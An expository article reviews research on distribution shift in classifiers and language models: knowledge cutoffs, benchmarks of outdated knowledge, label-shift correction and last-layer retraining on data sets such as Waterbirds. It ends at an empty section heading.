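# Do learned representations mislead deployed models after the data changes, and does information in the prompt correct them?

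## What does a trained model carry into a world that has changed?

Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to train a machine-learning model and the data it processes in use. Some shift is almost unavoidable because models stay in use after training ends, while hospitals admit different patients, officials leave their posts, and regulators change limits. Much of the theory concerns classifiers, programs that sort an input such as an X-ray or an email into one of several categories. Language models, which produce text, now do much of the same sorting, but their prompts can contain newer information than their training data. An outdated answer therefore raises the questions of what the model carried over from training and why the prompt did not correct it.

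### Weights, representations and readouts

A model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a fixed procedure for combining them with an input. Training software runs examples through the model, measures how far each output is from the desired one, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. For a language model, the desired output is the next token (a word or piece of a word) in an existing text. Developers call this stage pretraining, and they follow it with further training on instructions and preferred answers. They then release the model, usually with its weights frozen. *Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) lists obstacles to frequent updates: the cost of training, repeating evaluation and safety checks each time, and catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new material damages older abilities.

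An X-ray enters a classifier as a grid of pixel brightnesses. The classifier's layers use arithmetic to turn the grid into other lists of numbers, called activations, and the pattern of activations is the model's representation of that X-ray. The readout is the part of the model that turns the representation into an answer. In a classifier, it is usually the last layer. For each category, this layer multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. A language model works in much the same way, except that its readout gives a probability for every possible next token.

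A model's representation and its readout can fail separately. If pneumonia and a healthy lung produce the same activations, no readout can tell them apart. But even when the activations do separate the two, the readout may misclassify new patients because its weights were fitted to last year's.

Parametric knowledge is what a language model can produce from its weights, without help from the prompt. The knowledge cutoff is the date after which the training data contains little or nothing. Anthropic's documentation page *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) gives a cutoff of June 2026 for a model released on September 1, 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives April 30, 2026. The gap between cutoff and release is short for both models, but it keeps growing after release for as long as people use them.

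A single cutoff date also doesn't show how coverage varies before it. Anthropic distinguishes the end of a model's training data from its "reliable" cutoff, the date through which its knowledge is most extensive. For the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, the reliable cutoff is February 2025, while Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* puts the end of the training data at July 2025, which leaves five months of presumably thin coverage. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) looked for such boundaries by testing a range of models on 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025, scoring each answer from 0 to 2, and searching for dates at which the average dropped. Claude Sonnet 4's average dropped twice, from 1.25 to 0.93 in February 2023 and then to 0.05 in December 2024, the second close to the cutoff its developer declared. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B had one drop,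 in September 2023, against a declared cutoff of July 2024. Refusals make these figures harder to interpret, since a model that declines to answer scores badly even if its weights hold the fact, and Claude Sonnet 4 declined 47% of the questions from the period between its two drops.

A model whose weights are frozen can still change its behaviour in response to examples or information in its prompt, which is called in-context learning. For example, if a user pastes in five customer messages, each followed by the department that handled it, and then a sixth with no department, the model will usually continue the pattern and name one. Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, describe this ability as generalising to unseen tasks after only a few examples. With retrieval, software automatically fetches documents from a search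 engine or database and places them in the prompt. Tablan and colleagues call retrieval the industry's current way to supply knowledge to agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools.

In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, the attention layers relate each token to earlier tokens in the prompt, while the feedforward layers hold what the model learned in training. *Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026) treats the two as short-term and long-term memory, with nothing to carry material from one to the other, and compares the result to anterograde amnesia, a condition in which a person keeps old memories but forms no new ones. This division is a simplification, since attention layers also have trained weights, but the model still loses whatever it picked up from a prompt when the session ends, unless another system stores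 it and supplies it again.

### Covariate, label and concept shift

Here x is an input and y is its correct answer. P(x) is how often each input occurs, P(y) is how often each answer occurs, and P(y|x) is how probable each answer is for a given input.

In covariate shift, P(x) changes but P(y|x) does not. The textbook chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift* gives the example of a classifier that is trained on photographs of cats and dogs and then has to classify cartoons of them. A cartoon cat is still a cat, but the classifier's weights were fitted only to photographs. The chapter also describes a company that trained a roadside detector for self-driving cars on images from a game engine. The engine drew every roadside with the same texture, so the detector learned to rely on that texture and failed disastrously in a real car.

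In label shift, P(y), the frequency of each category, changes while P(x|y), the distribution of inputs within each category, stays the same. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) describes a hypothetical pneumonia predictor built in August, when 0.1% of the patients in the training data have the disease. In January the unchanged predictor flags 5% of patients. An outbreak makes pneumonia more common without changing how it looks on an X-ray. Label shift is therefore the natural assumption when the category causes the input, as diseases cause symptoms.

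Concept shift changes the meaning of the answer, so the same input now calls for a different y. For example, diagnostic criteria for mental illness get revised, and job titles change over time. The textbook's geographical example is the name for soft drinks in the United States, which varies by region. A change in P(y|x) is not enough to identify concept shift, though definitions often reduce it to that, as a table in the thesis *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) does. Label shift also changes P(y|x): during an epidemic, a cough becomes stronger evidence of pneumonia. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) separates the two by P(x|y), which stays the same under label shift and changes under concept shift.

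The distinction affects how a change can be detected. If everyone agreed overnight to swap the words "cat" and "dog", the images would look the same as before, and no amount of unlabelled data could reveal that every answer the model gave was now wrong. Detecting the change would require labels that follow the new convention.

In real deployments, the type of shift is rarely obvious. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) followed a widely used model that warns staff of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model raised alerts for 9% of patients per day three weeks before each health system's first COVID-19 case and for 21% three weeks after. The University of Michigan switched the alerts off after nurses complained. The model may have been failing on an unfamiliar disease, which would be covariate shift. But hospitals had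 also cancelled elective surgery, so the remaining patients were sicker on average and more of the alerts may have been right. The study did not measure accuracy, and alert counts alone cannot distinguish between these explanations.

For language models, two forms of concept shift are worth distinguishing. In the first, a fact is superseded, so the correct answer to the same question changes, as when someone new takes over an office. In the second, a word or category is redefined, which changes the answers to every question that depends on it. Correcting a superseded fact may take one new sentence, but a redefined category requires a new rule, which the model must then apply to inputs whose old labels it saw many times in training.

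Pęzik and colleagues asked Llama 3.1, whose knowledge they date to about October 2023, whether a blood lead level of 15 micrograms per decilitre in factory workers calls for intervention. The model answered from older and laxer American standards, with no sign of doubt, although the European Union had set its limit at exactly that value in February 2024. This is one exchange, and the European limit did not change the American standards. Still, it illustrates an error that is easy to miss because the question doesn't mention a date.

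### A worked example of label shift

Suppose a clinical sign appears in 80% of people who have a disease and 20% of people who do not. Its likelihood ratio is 80/20, or 4. A classifier learns from data in which 10% of patients have the disease.

Among 1,000 such patients, 80 of the 100 who are sick show the sign, as do 180 of the 900 who are healthy. The probability of disease given the sign is 80/260, about 31%. If the prevalence rises to 40% and nothing else changes, 320 of 400 sick patients and 120 of 600 healthy ones show the sign, so the probability becomes 320/440, about 73%. The sign separates sick from healthy as well as it did before, but a frozen classifier still returns 31%. A clinic that treats at 50% or above would therefore send home patients who show the sign, even though most of them are sick.

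The repair is simple if someone knows the new prevalence. In terms of odds (the probability of disease divided by the probability of its absence), Bayes' rule says

odds after seeing the sign = likelihood ratio × odds before seeing it.

At 10% prevalence, the odds before seeing the sign are 1/9 and the odds after are 4/9. At 40%, the odds before are 2/3, six times as high, and the odds after are 8/3. Multiplying the odds in each of the classifier's outputs by six therefore updates them for patients with and without the sign, without changing the representation. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) derives the general form of this adjustment, which keeps the evidence term constant across populations and replaces only the prevalence term. *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* (2021) notes that researchers then don't need to extract a new biomarker.

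The old classifier's average output underestimates the new prevalence of 40%. The classifier returns 31% for patients with the sign and about 3% for those without, and since 44% of patients now show the sign, the average is about 15%. Lipton and colleagues make the same point about their January clinic, where the real rate probably exceeds the predictor's estimate of 5%. Their method recovers the rate without new diagnoses. If 80% of the sick and 20% of the healthy show the sign, a 44% rate among all patients implies a prevalence of 40%. This works as long as P(x|y) has stayed fixed and the predictor can tell the categories apart at all.

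This correction is harder to apply to a language model that classifies without task-specific training, because there is no known training prevalence to divide out. *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem, 2026) tests a substitute on Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability for each option its user lists. The substitute, called an "implicit prior", is the average of Jev's own predictions on a set of unlabelled examples. In shifts simulated by resampling test data, correcting with the implicit prior cut the gap between Jev's confidence and its accuracy by 2.7 percentage points on financial sentiment and 1.8 on hate speech, with no clear effect on three other datasets. These gains are small compared with Jev's existing errors. The odds calculation is exact only if the model's probabilities were right before the shift, and on hate speech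 the gap was already about 28 points. Recalibrating on labelled examples reduced the gap far more.

### Absent, wrongly weighted or unused

Three different faults can produce the same wrong output. Suppose a hospital replaces the classifier with a language model, which reads a patient's notes and returns 31% when the right figure is 73%.

The model may lack the information it needs. For example, a new strain of the disease might cause a rash that no training document connects with it. The rash then has no effect on the output, and rescaling the odds cannot distinguish patients with the rash from those without it. Someone must add the connection to the prompt or the weights. Retraining from scratch is too expensive to do often. *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (2026) describes a cheaper method, which resumes training on text from after the cutoff, and reports less damage to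 old abilities than earlier work would suggest.

Or the information may be present but wrongly weighted, as in the worked example. The new prevalence is strictly a missing fact, but it is a single number that applies to every patient, and the representation already contains the evidence about each individual. Changing the readout or adjusting its outputs is therefore enough, whereas retraining the whole model would risk damaging sound representations for no gain. Language models can have the same fault with facts. A model's weights may contain the newer answer, but the model may still give an older one because the training text repeated it far more often.

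Finally, the model may not use the information supplied in the prompt. The notes state that prevalence has risen to 40%, but the model still outputs 31%. Retrieving more documents with the same information or switching to a newer database is unlikely to help. The model has to use its prompt differently, which could be achieved through different instructions, a different presentation of the evidence, or training that rewards relying on the prompt. If these fail, ordinary software can do the calculation outside the model.

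This last fault, neglect of documents in the prompt, is hard to measure cleanly on realistic tasks. Tablan and colleagues used a simulated bank in which an agent must serve customers under rules scattered over roughly 700 policy documents. They report that the best published systems complete about 25% of the tasks when they have to search for the rules, and only about 40% when the test places the critical documents in the prompt. Retrieval therefore explains some of the failures, but most remain even when the documents are supplied. It is unclear how many of those come from neglecting the documents, because an agent can also fail by misreading the customer or by taking one wrong step in a long sequence.

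Tablan and colleagues tested their own remedy on the same bank. They stored short rules drawn from corrected failures and let the agent look them up. This raised Claude Sonnet 5's success rate from 25% to 40%, although the agent could already search the full set of policies. Tablan and colleagues work for the company that makes the memory system, and the corrections contained verified solutions to the same tasks the agent then retried, so part of the gain came from giving it the answers.

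## How do tests measure the harm done by changed data?

A model may score lower on newer material because that material is harder, so a lower score does not prove that the model is outdated. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (Thomas, Block and Goldblum, 2026) scored two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna, year by year on two tasks without web access. One task was to answer questions about news stories from 2007 to 2020. The other was to identify the papers cited by masked citations in scientific articles from 2012 to 2025. Both models did better on later news stories and worse on later articles.

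Neither trend shows whether the models were out of date. All the news stories appeared more than five years before the models' release, so the knowledge cutoff can't explain the improvement. The web may just contain more text about 2020 than about 2008. In the citation task, the models had to choose among the papers the article cites, so longer reference lists in recent articles would make the task harder for any model. A fairer test gives the same questions to two models whose training data ends at different dates.

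### The same test with different training dates

In *Mind the Gap* (2021), Lazaridou, Kuncoro and colleagues trained two copies of a language model with 287 million weights and tested both on the same 24,000 documents, 1,000 from each month of 2018 and 2019. The outdated copy's training text ended in September 2017. The control copy trained on the same amount of text, including some from 2018 and 2019 but none of the test documents. If the articles from one month were unusually long or difficult, both copies would do worse, and the difference between them would still reflect their training dates.

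Their measure was perplexity, which is higher the worse a model predicts a text. For a text of N words,

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ log p(word | earlier words)),

where p is the probability the model gave to the word that actually came next, and the sum runs over all N words. A model that gives every correct word a probability of 1/20 has a perplexity of 20, as if it were choosing blindly among 20 equally likely words.

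On a public collection of news, the control copy's perplexity was 21.11 and the outdated copy's was 22.45, about 6% higher. The gap was 8% on abstracts of scientific papers and 16% on a much larger news collection. These percentages do not show which field changes fastest, because a control trained on more current text sets a higher standard, and the controls differed in how much of their training text came from the test period. The share was 6% for the first news collection, 15% for the abstracts and 35% for the larger news collection.

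In all three collections, the gap was larger for test documents dated further from the end of training. Lazaridou and colleagues found the same pattern in other test years and in German news. A model with 60% more weights predicted better overall, but its performance declined at the same rate, and by late 2019 the smaller control copy outperformed it.

Predictions of proper nouns and numbers deteriorated fastest, and predictions deteriorated faster on politics and sport than on lifestyle topics. For words that were new or had become much more common, such as "Novichok", the outdated model's perplexity was about 110, against 22 for all words. It was 695 the first time such a word appeared in a document. The second time, it was 76 if the first occurrence was still within the text the model could process, and over 2,700 if it was not. Any word that has just appeared is likely to appear again,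 so some of this fall is not specific to new words. Still, the outdated model could use a word from its prompt that had rarely or never appeared in its training data.

Lazaridou and colleagues also tested whether higher perplexity meant worse answers. They asked models 438 questions about who held a given office in 2019, and accuracy was substantially lower when the training data ended earlier. They then gave models news articles from 2009 with questions about them. A model trained on data up to the end of 2008 and one trained on data up to the end of 2009 both scored 0.47 on F1, a measure of overlap with the correct answer. Having the answer in the prompt seems to have removed the disadvantage of older training data, although a one-year gap may have been too short to cause much harm.

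### Early attempts to track the decline

Loureiro, Barbieri and colleagues (2022), in *TimeLMs*, updated a language model every three months with 4.2 million new tweets and tested each version on tweets from every quarter of 2020 and 2021. Because their model fills in blanks, they measured pseudo-perplexity by hiding each word in turn and scoring the model's prediction from the words on both sides. They reported that pseudo-perplexity typically rose by almost 10% after one year. The version from early 2020 scored 13.7% worse on tweets from late 2021 than on tweets from its own quarter.

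These figures compare different tweets, and those from late 2021 were harder even for a model trained on both years, which had a pseudo-perplexity of 4.22 on tweets from late 2020 and 4.49 on those from late 2021. A small control experiment comes closer to isolating the effect of time. Updating the model with tweets from the last quarter of 2021 cut its pseudo-perplexity on that quarter from 4.565 to 4.463, while adding the same number of tweets from the previous quarter cut it only to 4.534. In this one comparison, then, about 30% of the improvement came from more data and the rest from newer data.

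In *Is Your LLM Outdated?*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested released models on multiple-choice questions from a forecasting site, such as which range a president's approval rating would fall into. OpenAI's GPT-4o answered 62% correctly for the period before its release, but only 39% for July and August 2024. This drop is not clear evidence of rapid ageing, because the questions and the task both differ between the two periods. The model may remember the outcome of an older question but has to predict the outcome of a newer one, which would be harder for any model, however recent its training data.

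The same study measured how well open models predicted new text from several websites. Predictions of BBC news worsened over time, while predictions of Wikipedia stayed about the same. When Zhu and colleagues had GPT-4o classify a sample from each, it labelled 98% of the Wikipedia text as historical and 92% of the BBC text as recent. New pages often describe old events, so a page's date doesn't reliably indicate the age of its content. Abstracts of scientific papers even became sharply more predictable around March 2024, and Zhu and colleagues suspect that researchers had begun to write more like language models.

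### Tests on a decade of web text

Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025), in *TiC-LM*, applied the idea of a control to 114 releases of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, from May 2013 to July 2024. They trained models with up to 3 billion weights on one release after another, saved a copy after each, and tested the copies on material from across the whole period. To allow for differences in difficulty, they computed a quantity called regret:

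regret(i, j) = log-perplexity of copy i on month j − log-perplexity of the oracle on month j.

Copy i is the model saved after month i, and the oracle is a model of the same size trained on all the months together. The table shows the average regret as a percentage difference in perplexity for a model with 3 billion weights that trained only on new text at each step.

| Test material | Same period as the end of training | Later periods |
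|---|---|---|
| General web pages | −1% | +16% |
| News sites | 0% | +10% |
| Wikipedia pages | +2% | +6% |
| Stack Overflow (programming questions) | +5% | +15% |
| PyTorch manual | 0% | +19% |
| NumPy manual | +7% | +7% |
| Mathematics questions | +3% | +1% |

The programming library NumPy dates from 1995, and PyTorch from 2016. A model trained on web text from 2013 could therefore learn a good deal about NumPy but nothing about PyTorch. An older model was at no disadvantage on newer mathematics questions. The early copies had also trained on less text than the oracle, which probably inflates the right-hand column. However, the same copies produced every row, so the difference in the amount of training text can't alone explain why the penalty is large for PyTorch and almost absent for mathematics.

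Training only on new text also left perplexity on general web pages from earlier months about 9% above the oracle's. Li and colleagues reduced this gap to under 1% by drawing half of each month's training text from earlier releases. This mixture improved performance on mathematics and NumPy but hurt it on Stack Overflow and PyTorch, so the best balance of old and new text depends on what the model is for.

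Thomas and colleagues removed the difference in training amount. They trained a separate model on each year of three web collections, with the same number of tokens each time, and calculated

excess loss(s, t) = L(s, t) − L(t, t),

where L(s, t) is the loss (the logarithm of perplexity) of a model trained on year s and tested on year t. The excess grew smoothly as the two years moved apart. It was also larger when a model trained on an earlier year had to predict a later one than in the reverse direction. This is the direction that matters for deployed models, which always meet text written after their training.

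Some of the change in the three collections drawn from Common Crawl comes from how the archive gathered pages. In 2017 Common Crawl widened its coverage, and the number of distinct sites doubled in one collection and tripled in the other two. All three changed most sharply that year. When a model trained on 2016 text is tested on 2018 text, the test therefore includes kinds of sites that the archive had previously left out, as well as new events.

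These experiments require training many models from scratch, so the models are small. Thomas and colleagues' yearly models had 411 million weights. *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* used models with up to 7–8 billion weights, but it covered a single update and relied mainly on one benchmark to test newer knowledge. How far the percentages carry over to the largest current models is unknown. Li and colleagues also had to rely on perplexity, because their results were too noisy to interpret when they scored accuracy instead.

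Thomas and colleagues measured how well past scores predict the next one for models that are already trained. Across 19 open models and 12 datasets, the previous year's score predicted a given year's score with about a third less error than the average of all earlier years did. An organisation that chooses a model using a benchmark that pools a decade of questions is therefore likely to misjudge how the model will perform next year.

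### What classifier tests can attribute to time

Data can also change without time passing. Thomas and colleagues recall an early handwriting-recognition competition in which the training samples came from Census workers and the test samples from high-school students. Systems with less than 1% error on the workers' handwriting did much worse on the students'. The test showed that the change of writers hurt accuracy, but it did not measure the effect of outdated training data.

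WILDS, which Koh, Sagawa and colleagues released in 2021, collects natural shifts of this kind. In one of its datasets, a classifier learns to recognise tumours in tissue slides from some hospitals and is tested on slides from another. Its accuracy may drop because the scanners, stains or patients differ, not because time has passed. In another dataset, a classifier trains on older satellite images and is tested on newer ones. Time is a more plausible cause of a drop there, though the places in the images may also differ.

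Wild-Time, released by Yao and colleagues in 2022, orders its data by date. One of its tasks is to identify a scientific paper's main subject from its title, choosing among 172 categories, with about two million papers from 2007 to 2022. Training on earlier papers and testing on later ones keeps the source and the task the same, which makes time the likely cause of any fall in accuracy. But Thomas and colleagues point out that each paper carries the date of an update, not of its first submission, so an old paper can count as a new one. The categories have also changed. Numerical analysis, for example, has a computer-science label in Wild-Time and a mathematics label in the current catalogue. A fall in accuracy could therefore reflect new topics, a different mix of subjects or a redefined category, which are different types of shift and need different fixes.

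Results on a re-collected test set can easily mislead. In 2019, Recht and colleagues built ImageNetV2 as a new test set for ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. They followed the original procedure as closely as they could, but classifiers scored 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new set. Since the team had tried to match the original photographs, including their approximate age, the drop was not good evidence that the classifiers were outdated. Recht and colleagues thought the new images were slightly harder. In 2020, Engstrom and colleagues reanalysed the results and traced most of the drop to noise in the human ratings used to match the difficulty of the two sets.

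A cleaner comparison keeps the test the same and varies only the age of the training examples. Thomas and colleagues did this with a language model trained to classify descriptions of software vulnerabilities by root cause. They used a fixed number of labelled examples, drawn either from all earlier years or from only the most recent year. Training on the recent examples gave higher accuracy on the following year's descriptions, by 2.6 percentage points on average. The effect is modest, but harder test items or a larger training set can't explain it.

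### Unreliable cutoffs and leaked answers

Outside researchers can't train a control copy of a commercial model, so they usually compare its answers about events before and after its knowledge cutoff. The result therefore depends on the cutoff date the developer gives. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) warn in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that developers publish cutoffs to tell users when answers become unreliable, and do not guarantee that the model has seen nothing later. A stated cutoff may also cover only pretraining, while later training on users' preferences adds some newer information.

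Paleka and colleagues give the example of a GPT-4o version with a stated cutoff of October 2023. Asked when President Biden met President Xi in 2023, it answered that it knew of no such meeting. When the researchers added an instruction giving its cutoff as November 2023, it named the correct date, November 15. The model may have learned the date from data after its stated cutoff, but they can't confirm this, because in October newspapers had already discussed a possible November visit and the model could have guessed the day.

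Cheng and colleagues (2024), cited by Pęzik and colleagues, found that a model's knowledge often lags behind its official cutoff, partly because new web crawls contain a lot of old text. In TiC-LM, performance on a given month of Wikipedia often peaked only after the model had trained on web releases from years later. Training data that ends in June may contain only the first, incomplete reports of that month's events.

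A model can receive later facts without any change to its weights. One source is the system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator places before the user's message. According to a report that Paleka and colleagues cite, the system prompt in Anthropic's Claude app mentioned Donald Trump's January 2025 inauguration, although the model's cutoff was November 2024. A tester who asked the app to name the president would wrongly attribute to the weights a fact that came from the prompt. Search tools can also supply later facts, even when the search is restricted by date. Paleka and colleagues limited a search to January through September 2024 and still found a page that mentioned the Nobel Peace Prize announced that October.

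Leaks of test items into the training data also distort the comparison. A model that has memorised answers to old questions will do worse on new ones even if nothing in the world has changed. Loureiro and colleagues suspected such a leak in an irony detection test, whose makers had labelled tweets as ironic if they carried the hashtag #irony. BERTweet, a model trained on tweets from the same period, scored 82 on this test, while the best of Loureiro and colleagues' own models scored 65. The models were close on most other tasks. BERTweet may have seen some of the test's tweets in training with the hashtag still attached.

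### Estimating a cutoff from behaviour

LLMLagBench estimates a model's cutoff from its answers instead of relying on the developer's date. Pęzik and colleagues used a language model to extract about 8,400 candidate questions from news reports, then selected 1,713 by hand. They rejected any that a model could answer before the event, such as the date of an annual holiday. The selected questions cover about seven events per week. The same language model scores the answers, and its scores agreed well with two human raters' on a sample of 500 questions.

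An algorithm finds the drops by ordering the scores by event date and dividing them into segments, each with its own average. It adds a new boundary only if the improvement in fit outweighs a fixed penalty. For xAI's Grok-4, it found drops in November 2024 and January 2025, close to the developer's stated cutoff of November 2024. Asking a model for its cutoff is less reliable than testing it. When asked, Grok-4 gave November 2023, a year before the first drop in its scores, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B gave September 2021, two years before the drop in its scores.

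Like all comparisons across dates, this method is weakened by using different questions before and after a boundary. Claude Sonnet 4's first drop came in February 2023, and Pęzik and colleagues suggest that such early drops may mark separate stages of training. But in their results, Google's Gemma 3 27B, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and two models from Mistral also show a drop within the same eight days, and four companies are unlikely to have all ended a stage of training in the same week. The questions may have become harder at that point, or the models may share a source of web text that has less material from then on. The drops near the end of each model's data are more convincing, because they come at different times in different models and often coincide with a steep rise in refusals.

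An estimated cutoff shows when a model's knowledge becomes sparse, but it doesn't measure the resulting harm. The harm also depends on whether a document in the prompt would override the old answer and whether an updated fact changes the model's answers to related questions, which need separate tests. LLMLagBench's questions are also directly about news events, which gives a model a reason to decline if it lacks the information, whereas the question that drew outdated advice on workplace lead levels mentioned no event.

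## When a classifier fails after a shift, is the representation at fault or the readout?

A classifier can lose accuracy on new data because its representation failed or because its readout did. Researchers can check which by freezing the representation, fitting a new readout to its activations and measuring how much accuracy recovers.

### Spurious features and the Waterbirds data

A spurious feature is a property of the input that accompanies the correct answer in the training data without determining it. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) gives the example of the tench, a fish shown in a fisherman's hands in most of its ImageNet photographs. It also describes pneumonia classifiers that relied on metal tokens specific to each hospital's X-rays. Such a classifier works only as long as the tokens are correlated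 with the disease.

Sagawa and colleagues designed the Waterbirds data set, introduced in 2019, to create this problem. It combines birds from one collection of photographs with backgrounds from another, and the classifier has to decide whether each bird is a waterbird or a landbird. Waterbirds appear on water and landbirds on land in 95% of the training images, all but 240 of 4,795.

The test measures accuracy separately for each of the four combinations of bird and background, and the lowest is the worst-group accuracy. A classifier that used only the background would get 95% of the training images right but every mismatched image wrong, so average accuracy alone would hide the failure. If mismatched images become more common after deployment, the change is a covariate shift.

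Kirichenko and colleagues first tested whether ordinary training had taught their networks anything about the birds. They trained one network on the usual 95% mixture and another on matching images only. On test images with real backgrounds, worst-group accuracy was 73.8% for the first network and 38.4% for the second. With plain grey backgrounds, both reached about 94%, close to the 95.5% of a network trained only on birds against grey.

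The readout's scores, before conversion into probabilities, suggest why the background did so much harm. The score for a whole image was roughly the score for the bird alone plus the score for the background alone. If a duck adds 2 points in favour of "waterbird" and the forest behind it subtracts 3, the total is −1, and the classifier answers "landbird" even though it has detected the duck.

### Refitting the readout

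The grey test removes the competing evidence, so it can't show whether the readout could be corrected on ordinary images. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this with last-layer retraining. They started with ResNet-50, a standard image network pretrained on ImageNet, and trained all its layers on Waterbirds in the usual way. They then froze every layer except the last. For each image in a small set with equal numbers from the four groups, they recorded the 2,048 activations that the last layer receives.

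Next they replaced the last layer with a new one, fitted to predict the correct labels from these activations. The set contained only about 500 images, far fewer than the number of activations, so they added a penalty that pushes unhelpful weights to zero. They repeated the fit on ten random balanced subsets and averaged the weights. They then compared the old and new layers on the same test images.

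The table gives the results for Waterbirds and three other data sets. The CelebA task is to recognise blond hair, and blond men make up only 1% of the data. The CivilComments task is to recognise toxic comments, and the spurious feature is the mention of groups such as women or Muslims. The MultiNLI task is to judge whether one sentence contradicts another, follows from it or does neither, and the spurious feature is the presence of words such as "no" and "never".

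| Data and training | Worst group before | Worst group after | Average before | Average after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| Waterbirds, network trained without mismatched images | 31.9% | 89.9% | 96.0% | 94.3% |
| Waterbirds, network not pretrained on ImageNet | 6.9% | 53.9% | 88.0% | 62.6% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 92.1% | 87.2% |
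| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |

In the first row, the representation stays the same, so the whole 18-point gain comes from the readout. The resulting accuracy is about as good as the 91.9% reached by a network trained throughout on balanced backgrounds, so the representation can account for little of the original error. When Kirichenko and colleagues instead retrained every layer from scratch on the small balanced set, worst-group accuracy was only 35.6%.

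The average fell by about four points because it weights the groups by their share of the training data, where the background helps predict the label. A clinic or wildlife survey whose data still resembled the training data would do better with the old readout, so whether that readout is at fault depends on the data the classifier is used on.

The gains on text were smaller. Group DRO, which trains the whole network to do well on its worst group, reached 69.9% on CivilComments, no better than a refitted readout. It reached 77.7% on MultiNLI, three points better than a refitted readout, so some of the error there may come from the representation.

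### Why refitting needs labels

Kirichenko and colleagues also reversed the Waterbirds task, so that networks had to classify the background and the bird was the spurious feature. The readout then made errors because it relied on the bird, and worst-group accuracy was 77.4%. The two tasks use the same kind of images and differ only in the labels. A duck in a forest should be classified as "waterbird" in one task and "land" in the other, so labels are needed to determine which answer a new readout should give.

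The label-shift correction needs no new labels, but it fails here because P(x|y) changes when waterbirds appear on land more often than before. The new labels must come from examples that break the old association, though these examples need not exactly match the proportions found in deployment.

LaBonte and colleagues (2023) found that refitting the last layer could raise worst-group accuracy even when the new labelled set was as unbalanced as the training data, which seemed to weaken the requirement for balanced data. To find the cause, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, varied the ratio of minority to majority examples from 0.05 to 1, separately for the network's training and for the refit, while keeping the amount of data constant. Refitting gave significant gains only when its data were better balanced than the data used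 to train the network.

The earlier gains had other explanations. On Waterbirds, the refit had used validation data, which are better balanced than the training data. On CelebA and CivilComments, the original networks had been trained with a balancing method that made them worse, so the refit had more room to improve them. Hill and colleagues also found that a readout refitted at a given group ratio scored about the same as a whole network trained at that ratio. This supports the view that group balance mainly affects the readout, but it also means refitting on more of the old data is unlikely to correct the error.

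Group labels are less essential than answer labels. A method that Qiu and colleagues published in 2023 gives more weight to held-out examples on which the old classifier did poorly, and many of these will be mismatched images. The method needs the correct answer for each example and enough mismatched examples to learn from, but no background labels.

### When the representation lacks what is needed

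A successful refit shows that the activations contain the necessary information, but not where the network learned it. Kirichenko and colleagues fitted a readout to a network trained only on ImageNet and reached 88.7% accuracy on the worst Waterbirds group. The network trained on Waterbirds without mismatched images reached 89.9%. Because the results are close, much of what the second network represented about birds probably came from ImageNet.

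Without ImageNet pretraining, the refit raised worst-group accuracy only to 53.9%, little better than chance. The training set, with fewer than 5,000 images, seems to have been too small for the network to learn to recognise the birds. On CelebA, which has far more training images, a network without this pretraining reached 85.0% after refitting.

In some cases both parts are at fault. Kirichenko and colleagues trained small networks to recognise handwritten digits whose colour was linked to their category. When the link was perfect in training, worst-group accuracy on recoloured digits was 0%. Refitting the readout raised it to 77.3%, against 94.5% for a network trained on digits with no link between colour and category. This closed most of the gap, but about 17 points remained.

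Refitting the readout also works less well when the relevant feature is harder to learn. In another test, each image had a handwritten 0 or 1 in its top half and a harder object below, which determined the label. When the digit always matched the label in training, refitting worked well if the object was another digit or an item of clothing, but not if it was a car or truck. When the digit and label disagreed in just 1% of training images, the refitted readout could tell cars from trucks almost as well as a network trained without the digits. A few exceptions in the original training data can therefore determine whether refitting works later.

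Refitting helped much less with texture bias, the tendency of ImageNet networks to classify objects by texture rather than shape. On images where the two conflict, an ordinary network followed shape 21.4% of the time. Refitting its readout on images stripped of their usual texture raised this to 34.0%, while training the whole network on those images raised it to 81.4%. Refitting also helped little on ImageNet-R, a set of paintings, cartoons and other renditions of ImageNet objects. The best refit raised accuracy from 23.8% to 27.2%, and training the whole network on the same data raised it to 27.6%, both far below the 76% that the original network scored on ordinary photographs.

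On medical data, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) found in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* that refitting the last layer could improve accuracy on the worst-performing group, but that the refitted classifier remained susceptible to spurious correlations. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) still describes refitting on a frozen representation as the state-of-the-art approach to accuracy across groups.

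### How fine-tuning can distort a good representation

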